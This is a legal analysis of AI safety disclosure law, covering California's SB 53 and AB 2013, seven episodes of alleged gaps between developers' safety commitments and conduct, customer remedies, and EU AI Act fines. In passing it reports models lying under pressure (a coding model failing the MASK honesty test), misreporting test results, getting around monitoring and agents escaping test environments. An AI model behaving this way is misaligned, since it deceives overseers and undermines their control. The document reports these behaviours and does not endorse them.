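The closest comparison with a safety framework is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a November 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling on two California climate laws. One law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court let California require data on a company's direct emissions and purchased energy, which it treated as commercial speech, but blocked a duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers, partly because other companies held the data. The second law would make companies publish reports on how climate change threatens their finances. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it called for predictions about uncertain conditions and value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit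 Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and predictions. How much outside evaluators took part in testing is a fact about the past, like direct emissions. An assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction, and the risk often depends on what criminals might do with the model. A developer could also cite *X Corp.* and argue that its framework reveals editorial choices because it determines which questions a model will refuse. That argument would not cover the parts of the framework about sandboxing agents or protecting a model from theft.

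California could answer that SB 53 concerns the dangers of a company's own product, whereas the climate reports concerned outside threats to its business. A developer knows much more about its model than anyone else, and the law leaves it free to conclude that the risk is low. SB 53 also regulates conduct, since a large developer must follow its own framework. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note that courts are lenient in reviewing disclosures that are part of a broader regulatory system not mainly about speech. But the trial judge in the climate case refused to treat the climate disclosure laws as part of such a system, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

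In *Sanchez*, the court decided only whether to block the laws while the case continued, and it split 2–1. Judge Bennett would have blocked the direct-emissions rule too, reasoning that data does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, SB 53's general ban on false statements could survive, because it covers whatever a developer chooses to say. The separate ban on lying about a framework would matter only for companies that published one voluntarily. The ban in the first version of New York's law was tied to the required documents, so it would have had almost no effect without them.

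### xAI's suit over training data

Of the legal challenges to AI disclosure laws, the one furthest along concerns a much milder statute, California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was unconstitutionally vague.

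In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex (2026). He also criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). A company that could show exactly which trade secret a summary would expose might do better.

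The two sides disagree mainly about the level of scrutiny. xAI wants strict scrutiny, and the trial court applied intermediate scrutiny. California wants the most lenient test, which would require little more than that the law be reasonable. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label. That comparison fits a list of data sources better than a forecast of catastrophe. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, make a similar distinction in a passage that the three free-speech groups quote. They find training-data laws easier to defend when the laws demand facts than when they demand interpretive judgments, such as assessments of possible bias.

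Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts. Such a ruling now looks less likely. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position when they heard the appeal on 18 November, and that they cited the court's recent rulings on climate and drug-price disclosures. They had not published a decision as of 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A win for California would help the factual parts of a transparency report but would not settle whether requiring risk assessments is valid.

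### Federal challenges under Executive Order 14365

In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The following month, the Justice Department set up a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws. According to an internal memo reported in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force planned to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise illegal.

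The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, when it moved to join another xAI suit, over a Colorado law meant to prevent discrimination by algorithms, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI raised developers' free-speech rights, but the department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, alleging that Colorado pushed companies to take race and sex into account. That argument would not help against a ban on lying about catastrophic risk.

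### Would the bans survive?

California's best argument comes from *Alvarez* itself. Four justices thought the public could answer Alvarez's lie with the truth, for instance by looking him up in a database of medal winners. Nobody outside a frontier developer can look up its failed tests, so a false claim about them may go uncorrected until a disaster. SB 53 also covers only material falsehoods by companies about their own models and risk management, and it excuses honest and reasonable mistakes.

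The best argument against the bans is their breadth. The same four justices criticised the Stolen Valor Act for punishing a lie told anywhere, to anyone, whether or not the liar gained by it. SB 53 also applies in almost any setting and requires no proof of gain, reliance or harm. The state doesn't have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false, and the law covers a subject that legislators and voters are debating.

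A developer probably could not get the whole ban struck down. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it would have to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, and California has many legitimate uses for the law against false sales claims and false test results. A developer penalised over an executive's essay or testimony would have a much better chance of defeating that penalty alone. Legislators could remove most of this risk by requiring proof of a knowing falsehood for statements outside sales material and required documents.

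## Would past gaps between safety claims and conduct have been punishable?

Developers would probably have escaped liability for most of the broken safety commitments that critics documented before 2026. No statute then required a developer to keep such a commitment, so an enforcer would have had to rely on general consumer law. SB 53 changed that in January 2026, and the wording of a large developer's framework now matters much more. No court has ruled on the seven episodes discussed here, so each likely result is a prediction.

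### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" over four years. In May 2024 the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it, but he did not address the 20% figure.

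The pledge was a promise, but it was less precise than it looks. The words "secured to date" limited it to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the company could have used far less than 20% of its later, larger supply and still kept its word. It could also have argued in 2024 that it had until 2027 to provide the rest, and that it had promised the computing power to an "effort", which other teams could continue.

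The FTC or California could have brought a deception case, and under the Gateway Learning approach neither would have had to prove that OpenAI never meant to provide the promised computing power. They would have struggled to prove materiality, because few people subscribe to ChatGPT based on how OpenAI allocates computing power among its researchers. A scientist who left another job to join the team might have had a stronger claim, for fraud, but would have had to prove that OpenAI did not intend to keep the promise when it made it. Only the company's allocation records could show how much computing power the team received. California has four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), so the deadline may not have passed.

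### xAI's deadline and its honesty limit

xAI was among the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version followed in August, six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind several of these allegations, and reports no reply from xAI about the delay. xAI's best defence is that a thin draft is still a framework. A consumer case would almost certainly have failed anyway, since the company made the promise to governments and few customers would have noticed the date.

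In the August framework, xAI made a much firmer promise not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe when someone pressures it to lie. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do.

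If the framework contained no exception for coding models, xAI broke its promise by a wide margin. A buyer could reasonably care, because a coding agent that lies may report that its program passed tests it failed. But xAI published the score in the model's documentation, so a customer who read it knew the truth. No law in August 2025 punished the broken promise itself. Under SB 53, disclosing the score would be no defence, but an enforcer would still have to show that Grok Code Fast 1 took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is uncertain for a model built to be fast and cheap.

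### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", and in Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments. Google explained the delay by saying that the March version was "experimental".

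Neither pledge set a deadline, so Google could say that it kept both. An enforcer would also have had to find a claim to customers that the delay made false. SB 53 now requires the report before or at the same time as deployment, so a developer can no longer argue about timing. It could still argue that a release was experimental, because the statute does not count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would struggle to use that exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it offered the March version to paying subscribers.

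### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards for that level. For "large-scale internal deployment", they include safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these misalignment safeguards in place.

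OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it was confident that it had complied. It said the framework required the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me."

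OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table's column on risks, where the company describes how an autonomous model could get around its monitoring, but the column on safeguards contains no such condition. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments it might make in a report on misalignment safeguards. That suggests the company should explain in the report why low autonomy makes the model safe, rather than skip the safeguards because it believes autonomy is low. The critics therefore have the better reading, although OpenAI could still contest it.

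OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it checked internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The company could hardly argue that it had met the requirement some other way, so the dispute over wording is decisive. It also conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. According to the system card, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, saw the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. That is some evidence of autonomy, but the account does not establish how much the government's experts guided the work.

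SB 53 does not specify whether a court should read a framework as its author meant it or as the public would understand it. In contract cases, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. A developer facing a penalty would reply that the state should not punish it for breaking an unclear rule. If intention matters, it also matters when OpenAI adopted its reading. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. Minutes from 2025 in which its safety advisers applied the narrow reading would help it greatly, while an email proposing that reading in the week of the launch would make it look like an excuse.

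OpenAI might also present its note in the system card as a change to the framework. SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing material changes would then apply, and a promise to clarify the wording in future versions would not meet it.

The state would have a weaker case that OpenAI made a false statement, because OpenAI disclosed the gap in the system card. That disclosure makes the good-faith exception easier to invoke for the statement, though not for the broken promise. But the card's introduction describes the High classification as "activating the associated safeguards", and a reader who stopped there would assume that all of them were in place.

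The state would also have to prove that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required. OpenAI published a separate framework for that purpose in May 2026, and it could point out that the Preparedness Framework covers only far larger disasters, involving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But SB 53 required a framework from January, so OpenAI would have to identify another document that filled the role in February.

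The state could plausibly win on the broken promise if it proved that OpenAI was already using the model internally on a large scale. The system card mentions monitoring "all internal Codex usage" but does not give the extent of that usage. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its framework to run risk evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." When the Midas Project asked whether it had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations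 applied. Google later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. This is plausible but not proven, because a model can score much higher when it has more time to reason. A puzzle score is also weak evidence of greater catastrophic risk.

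If Google was right about the underlying model, it probably complied. Its framework promised evaluations, and the company says it ran them. SB 53, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a new public report only for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and lets each developer describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

If Gallagher is right, Google deployed a new frontier model for seven days without the required report, and the spokesperson's answer was a false statement of fact about how the company was applying its framework. Google might argue that a week's delay is immaterial, but the reporting duty has no grace period. It might also rely on the good-faith exception if the spokesperson had been given wrong information, though someone at Google would have known which model the company was running. An investigator could settle most of this case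 by checking the deployment records for that week.

### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation concerns the framework that OpenAI published in May. The framework sets risk tiers from one to three for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, and it lists harmful manipulation as a fourth category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

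OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the May document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements." That description understates the May document's legal role. In it, OpenAI designates the document as "our Frontier AI Framework" under the California act, so the duty to comply plainly applies to it.

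The wording of the new framework helps OpenAI more. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is weaker than the commitment Forlini describes, to assign each new model a tier in every category. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" but did not promise to publish the tiers. It also called its approach to manipulation and most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. A claim based only on the missing tier numbers would probably fail.

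The missing tier number hardly matters for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level under the Preparedness Framework. That level's definition is almost word for word the same as Tier 3's in the newer framework, so anyone who compared the two could work out the tier.

OpenAI is most exposed to liability over loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers AI that improves itself but, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment of loss of control as a whole. OpenAI stated in the May framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of that risk. If OpenAI assessed loss of control but published no summary with the model, it probably broke SB 53's reporting duty. If it made no assessment, its statement in the May framework looks false. OpenAI's best defence would be that its published tests of deceptive or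 unauthorised behaviour amount to the required summary, even without a section under that name. A court would have to compare those tests with the internal assessment, which outsiders have not seen.

Astra also raises a question about OpenAI's older framework, from 2025. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, but OpenAI's framework still contained one. OpenAI would halt further development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had "specified" safeguards that met a Critical standard. Fortune (2026) reported in July, after the Hugging Face attack, that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines.

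That dispute could depend on the word "specified", because a company can specify a safeguard in writing before anyone builds it. But OpenAI also promised elsewhere in the framework to have sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so a written standard alone would not satisfy all its commitments. To prove a breach, the state would need to know when OpenAI first concluded that a model was Critical, when it set the standard and what work continued in between. It would also have to show that SB 53 still made the older framework binding after OpenAI designated the new one in May. If it could not, it would have to rely on consumer law and show that the promise was material to customers.

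### The seven episodes compared

| Episode | Type of statement | Main law at the time | Best defence | Likely result | Internal records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge, 2023 | Promise | Consumer law, fraud | Four years to deliver, and not material to customers | Probably no liability | Computing allocations, intentions in July 2023 |
| xAI's late framework, 2025 | Promise | Consumer law | The draft counted | No liability | Few |
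| xAI's honesty limit, 2025 | Promise | Consumer law | Limit did not cover coding models, and xAI disclosed the score | Probably no liability then, but a likely breach under SB 53 if it covered the model | Training computation, internal reading of the limit |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 2025 | Promise | Consumer law | No deadline, experimental release | Probably no liability | Reason for the delay |
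| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Promise, and a factual claim about safeguards | SB 53 | Safeguards required only with long-range autonomy | Plausible breach of framework, weak false-statement case | Scale of internal use, earlier readings of the framework |
| Google's Deep Think, February 2026 | Promise, and a factual claim about the model | SB 53 | Same underlying model, further tests done | Depends on which model Google ran | Deployment records |
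| OpenAI's missing tiers, June to September 2026 | Promise, and a factual claim about current practice | SB 53 | No promise to publish tiers | Weak on tiers, stronger on loss of control | Risk assessments for each release |

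## Can businesses that build on a model recover if its safety was misdescribed?

A business that builds on a frontier model can usually recover its full losses from a false safety claim only if the developer lied. If the developer made an honest or careless mistake, its standard contract will probably limit the customer's recovery to about a year's fees.

A hypothetical hospital software firm chooses a model for a tool that answers nurses' questions about medicines because the system card states that "fewer than one in 1,000 medical answers are harmful". In use, one in 50 answers is harmful. The firm withdraws the tool and pays its hospital customers $6 million in refunds and compensation. It paid the developer $400,000 over the previous 12 months.

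### Is the system card part of the bargain?

An express warranty is a seller's promise or factual claim that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller can give one without using the word "warranty". The buyer may not need to prove reliance. In *Weinstat v. Dentsply* (2010), a California appeals court held that dentists did not have to prove they had relied on the directions that came with a dental device. The hospital firm did rely on the card, and the figure "one in 1,000" is too specific to be puffery.

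The code's warranty rules, however, cover sales of goods. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), a federal appeals court treated software for medical laboratories as goods under California law. But the hospital firm never receives a copy of the model. It sends questions to the developer's computers and gets answers, which looks more like a service. If a court agreed, the firm would have to rely on a promise in the contract itself.

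OpenAI's contract may warrant that its models match their published safety descriptions. In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warrants that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which includes documentation it makes publicly available. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier contract, contained the same warranty. A system card is public and documents the model, so it fits the definition. OpenAI could reply that "documentation" in a software contract means the technical manual. California courts can resolve an ambiguity like this against the party that wrote the contract.

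Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give the firm much less basis for a claim. Anthropic warrants little beyond its authority to enter into the contract and provides its services "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". An integration clause makes the written terms the parties' "entire understanding", which normally stops a customer from adding promises made elsewhere to the contract. The terms also provide that neither party counts as the drafter, so the firm could not ask a court to interpret ambiguous wording against Anthropic.

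A large customer could avoid this problem by writing the card's figure into its order form, which would make the figure an express promise. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives the order form priority over every other document, and xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* also uses order forms to specify what the customer is buying. The contract's cap on damages could still apply.

The code also implies some warranties that the seller never stated. Goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose, and for the buyer's particular purpose if the seller knows of it and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment. A seller can exclude both warranties with a conspicuous disclaimer, and OpenAI and Anthropic do so in capital letters. Courts usually enforce these disclaimers between businesses. OpenAI adds in its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, that its services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis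 or treatment of any health condition". The firm could point out that OpenAI sells a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare, but in that product's terms OpenAI tells users to verify the information it provides and exercise independent professional judgment.

### Fraud, carelessness and reliance

The firm has a better chance of recovering its full loss if it can prove fraud. But even if an internal test had found that one in 60 answers was harmful, and the executive who approved the card had seen the result, the firm would still have to show that it was justified in relying on the card.

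The developer would probably argue that a firm selling to hospitals should have tested the model itself or looked for independent results. Fortune (2026) describes one source of such results, NOHARM, a benchmark that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two specialist medical tools on 1,100 real clinical cases. If NOHARM results contradicting the card had been available before the firm signed, the firm would look careless for ignoring them. But in California a victim's carelessness is generally no defence to deliberate fraud unless it was plainly unreasonable to rely on the false statement.

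Anthropic also requires customers to warn their users that factual claims in its models' answers "may be false, incomplete, misleading". This warning would not defeat the fraud claim by itself, because a firm can accept that any one answer may be wrong and still rely on the developer's figure for how often harmful answers occur.

If nobody at the developer knew the figure was false, the firm could claim negligent misrepresentation, which requires proof that the developer had no reasonable grounds for believing the figure. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars a buyer from using tort law (the law of wrongs such as negligence) to recover purely financial losses from a disappointing deal. The rule holds the parties to how they divided the risk in their contract.

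The leading California exception comes from *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004). A supplier changed how it made a clutch for Robinson's helicopters but kept certifying that the part met the original specification. Robinson had to recall and replace clutches, though nobody had been hurt. The California Supreme Court let it recover for fraud because the false certificates had exposed it to liability if someone was injured. The hospital firm similarly relied on a false document when it bought a component, and patients could sue it. However, the ruling concerned deliberate misrepresentation, and federal judges applying California law have disagreed about whether careless statements are also exempt from the rule.

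An integration clause does not block a fraud claim in California. The state's Supreme Court held in *Riverisland* (2013) that a party may use outside statements to prove fraud even if they contradict the written contract. Some contracts also have the customer declare that it relied on no outside statement. Delaware courts generally enforce such declarations between sophisticated businesses, while California courts do not let them excuse deliberate fraud. The integration clauses in OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Anthropic's terms contain no such declaration, and both companies choose California law for US customers.

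### Liability caps and indemnities

Anthropic limits damages to the fees the customer paid "in the previous 12 months" and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar cap. The version dated 1 January 2026 still excludes "indirect, punitive, incidental, special, consequential, or exemplary damages", according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks the contract. Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini models, also had a 12-month cap in its standard terms as of 2025. Under any of these caps, the hospital firm could recover at most $400,000, one-fifteenth of what it paid the hospitals.

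The three companies allow different exceptions to their liability caps. OpenAI's 2025 cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and Google's did not apply to fraud. Anthropic exempts only its indemnity obligations, but its cap applies only as far as the law permits.

California law does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract also cannot limit damages for wilful wrongdoing, though it can still limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. Proof that the developer knew the card was false, such as an email, could therefore be worth $5.6 million to the hospital firm.

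Courts occasionally set aside a limit on liability without proof of fraud. In *RRX*, the supplier failed to fix its laboratory software, so its promise to repair faults was worthless. The court let the customer recover consequential losses even though the contract excluded them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to prevent this result with terms that apply their limits even if a remedy fails of its "essential purpose", the test used in *RRX*. Courts may also refuse to enforce an unconscionable (grossly unfair) clause, but will rarely do so for a business whose only loss is financial.

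The developer's indemnity, a promise to cover claims by outsiders, probably would not pay the hospitals, because all three developers' indemnities mainly cover intellectual property. They would help the firm if an author sued over copied text, but not if a patient sued over a dangerous dose.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customers' applications. If a hospital sued OpenAI over the nursing tool, the firm might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs as well as its own. Anthropic's narrower indemnity covers claims over customers' data and prohibited uses, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud or breach of contract.

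OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration, so even a successful claim might produce no public ruling for the next customer to cite.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The closest large software case is Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike, whose faulty security update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers in July 2024. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports Delta's claim that it cancelled more than 7,000 flights and lost about $500 million.

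In May 2025, Georgia judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. She also allowed a narrowed claim that CrowdStrike had fraudulently promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" (The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that she dismissed Delta's claim of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission.

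Delta's contract with CrowdStrike capped liability and excluded indirect losses. Delta argued that applying the economic loss rule would defeat the two companies' intent. Judge Ellerbe disagreed because two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have opted out of the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. A small firm that clicks "I agree" has less bargaining power than Delta, but courts usually enforce online terms between businesses too.

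Delta's gross negligence claim rests partly on the allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on one computer. A model's customer could make a similar argument if a developer skipped an obvious medical test, and under OpenAI's 2025 terms, proving gross negligence would lift the cap. But FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's view that the claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely find in ordinary business deals. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected Georgia law to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of Delta's stated loss. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its financial filings, lists the case as still in discovery.

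CrowdStrike's investors sued over the company's statements about its testing, citing former employees who said it had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". In a decision made public in January 2026, a federal judge found two of its statements about federal security requirements questionable but dismissed the suit because the investors had not adequately alleged an intent to defraud. They may amend their complaint. Investors must meet a high standard when alleging intent under securities law, but the hospital firm would also struggle to prove fraud without the developer's internal test records.

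### When a rival can sue

The hospital firm cannot sue under the federal Lanham Act, which lets companies sue rivals over false advertising. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the US Supreme Court explained that the act does not protect a business whose supplier misled it into buying an inferior product. A competing developer that lost the hospital firm as a customer could sue, and no contract with the advertiser would limit its damages. A court can order the advertiser to stop making the false claims, and can award the plaintiff the advertiser's profits and up to three times the plaintiff's own losses.

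The competitor would have to show that the system card was "commercial advertising or promotion", which is easier if salespeople sent it to customers. It would also have to prove that the claim was false or misleading. Many claims in a system card cite tests as support, and a competitor can prove such a claim false or misleading by showing that the tests were unreliable or did not establish it, as a federal appeals court held in a 1997 case about grass seed.

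Recent suits over weight-loss drugs suggest how such a case might go. In one, a seller promoted an oral drug with a 22.5% weight-loss figure from Eli Lilly's trial of the injected version (Tushnet (2026), in *drug makers face rocky road in making claims against sellers*). The court let Lilly sue without matching each sale it lost to one the seller gained. A developer that advertised a new model with an older model's test results would invite the same accusation. In another suit, brought by Novo, the court was inclined to presume injury because the advertisements compared the rival products directly (Tushnet (2026), in *Novo struggles once again to allege deception by sellers of compounded drugs*). Novo still lost because it had not adequately alleged that the advertisements were false or misleading. Developers often publish tables comparing their models with competitors', which could make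 injury easier to prove.

Two medical AI companies are already suing each other over claims of this type. Doximity, whose chatbot for doctors came out of a partnership with OpenAI, accuses its rival OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*. OpenEvidence replied that its statements were true, came from third parties or were opinion, Bloomberg Law reports. In early 2026 a federal judge let Doximity pursue its false advertising claim without deciding whether OpenEvidence had misled anyone (Bloomberg Law).

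### When the deployer repeats the claim

Suppose the hospital firm also sells its tool to patients as an app and advertises that "fewer than one in 1,000 answers are harmful". The firm has now made the claim itself, so honestly copying the figure is no defense if the FTC or a state attorney general brings a consumer-protection case. It also needs its own evidence for the figure. The FTC demanded such evidence from Workado, even though someone else had built the model behind Workado's AI detector.

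The developer's card may be poor evidence for a claim about the app, even if the card is accurate. The firm has added its own instructions, medical records and filters, any of which could change how often the app gives harmful answers. The firm would do better to test the app itself, or to state that the figure comes from the developer's tests of the underlying model.

Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure it used in its marketing.

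Some software companies try to protect themselves by passing on the developer's warnings. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that repeat Anthropic's warning about unreliable answers almost word for word. Such a clause might help against a claim from a customer who trusted one wrong answer, but not against a claim from one who bought the product because of a misstated error rate.

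A misled patient may also find it easier to sue the firm than the developer. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court refused to hold Visa liable under the Unfair Competition Law for merchants' misleading lottery mailings, because Visa had played no part in the mailings. A developer could rely on that ruling if the patient saw only the firm's advertisement, but its defence would be weaker if it had supplied the false figure for business customers to repeat.

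Delta is in a similar position. A federal judge has let its passengers pursue some claims against the airline over the CrowdStrike outage (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). Travellers who sued CrowdStrike itself lost because a federal airline deregulation law overrode their claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. That law would not protect an AI developer from patients' claims, but the hospital firm could still owe patients far more than the $400,000 it might recover.

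## What does European Union law do about misleading safety information?

European Union law punishes developers more directly for misleading regulators than for misleading the public. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, allows fines for false or incomplete answers to regulators' questions, but unlike SB 53, it has no general ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Claims made to the public mostly fall under older consumer law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so it applies to the Californian developers too.

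### False answers to regulators

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

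A developer that makes an honest and careful mistake should therefore not be fined, much as under SB 53. But the word "incomplete" also covers omissions, which SB 53 does not expressly mention. If the Commission asked for every incident in which an agent left its test environment, and the developer described the 12 worst but left out 30 others, the Commission could fine the developer even though everything it wrote was accurate.

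A developer would risk a fine for the reply itself if it answered the Commission largely with public information, as California accuses OpenAI of doing. It could still decline some questions. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, that a company must supply facts and documents but need not admit that it broke the law. If the same limit applies here, the Commission could make a developer say when it learned that its agents had escaped, but not whether its monitoring was unlawfully weak.

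Misleading a national authority carries a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* limits this fine to information supplied "in reply to a request". The clause does not mention intention or negligence. The EU's data protection law does not expressly require either, but in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court of Justice held that a fine under that law requires one or the other. A company that misled an authority despite taking care could therefore probably avoid a fine under the AI Act.

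The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left Article 101 unchanged. But it put the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, in sole charge of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026). False answers about these systems, which include ChatGPT, fall under the lower maximum fine. OpenAI could therefore face a fine of up to 3% of its turnover for misleading officials about a GPT model, but up to 1% for misleading them about ChatGPT.

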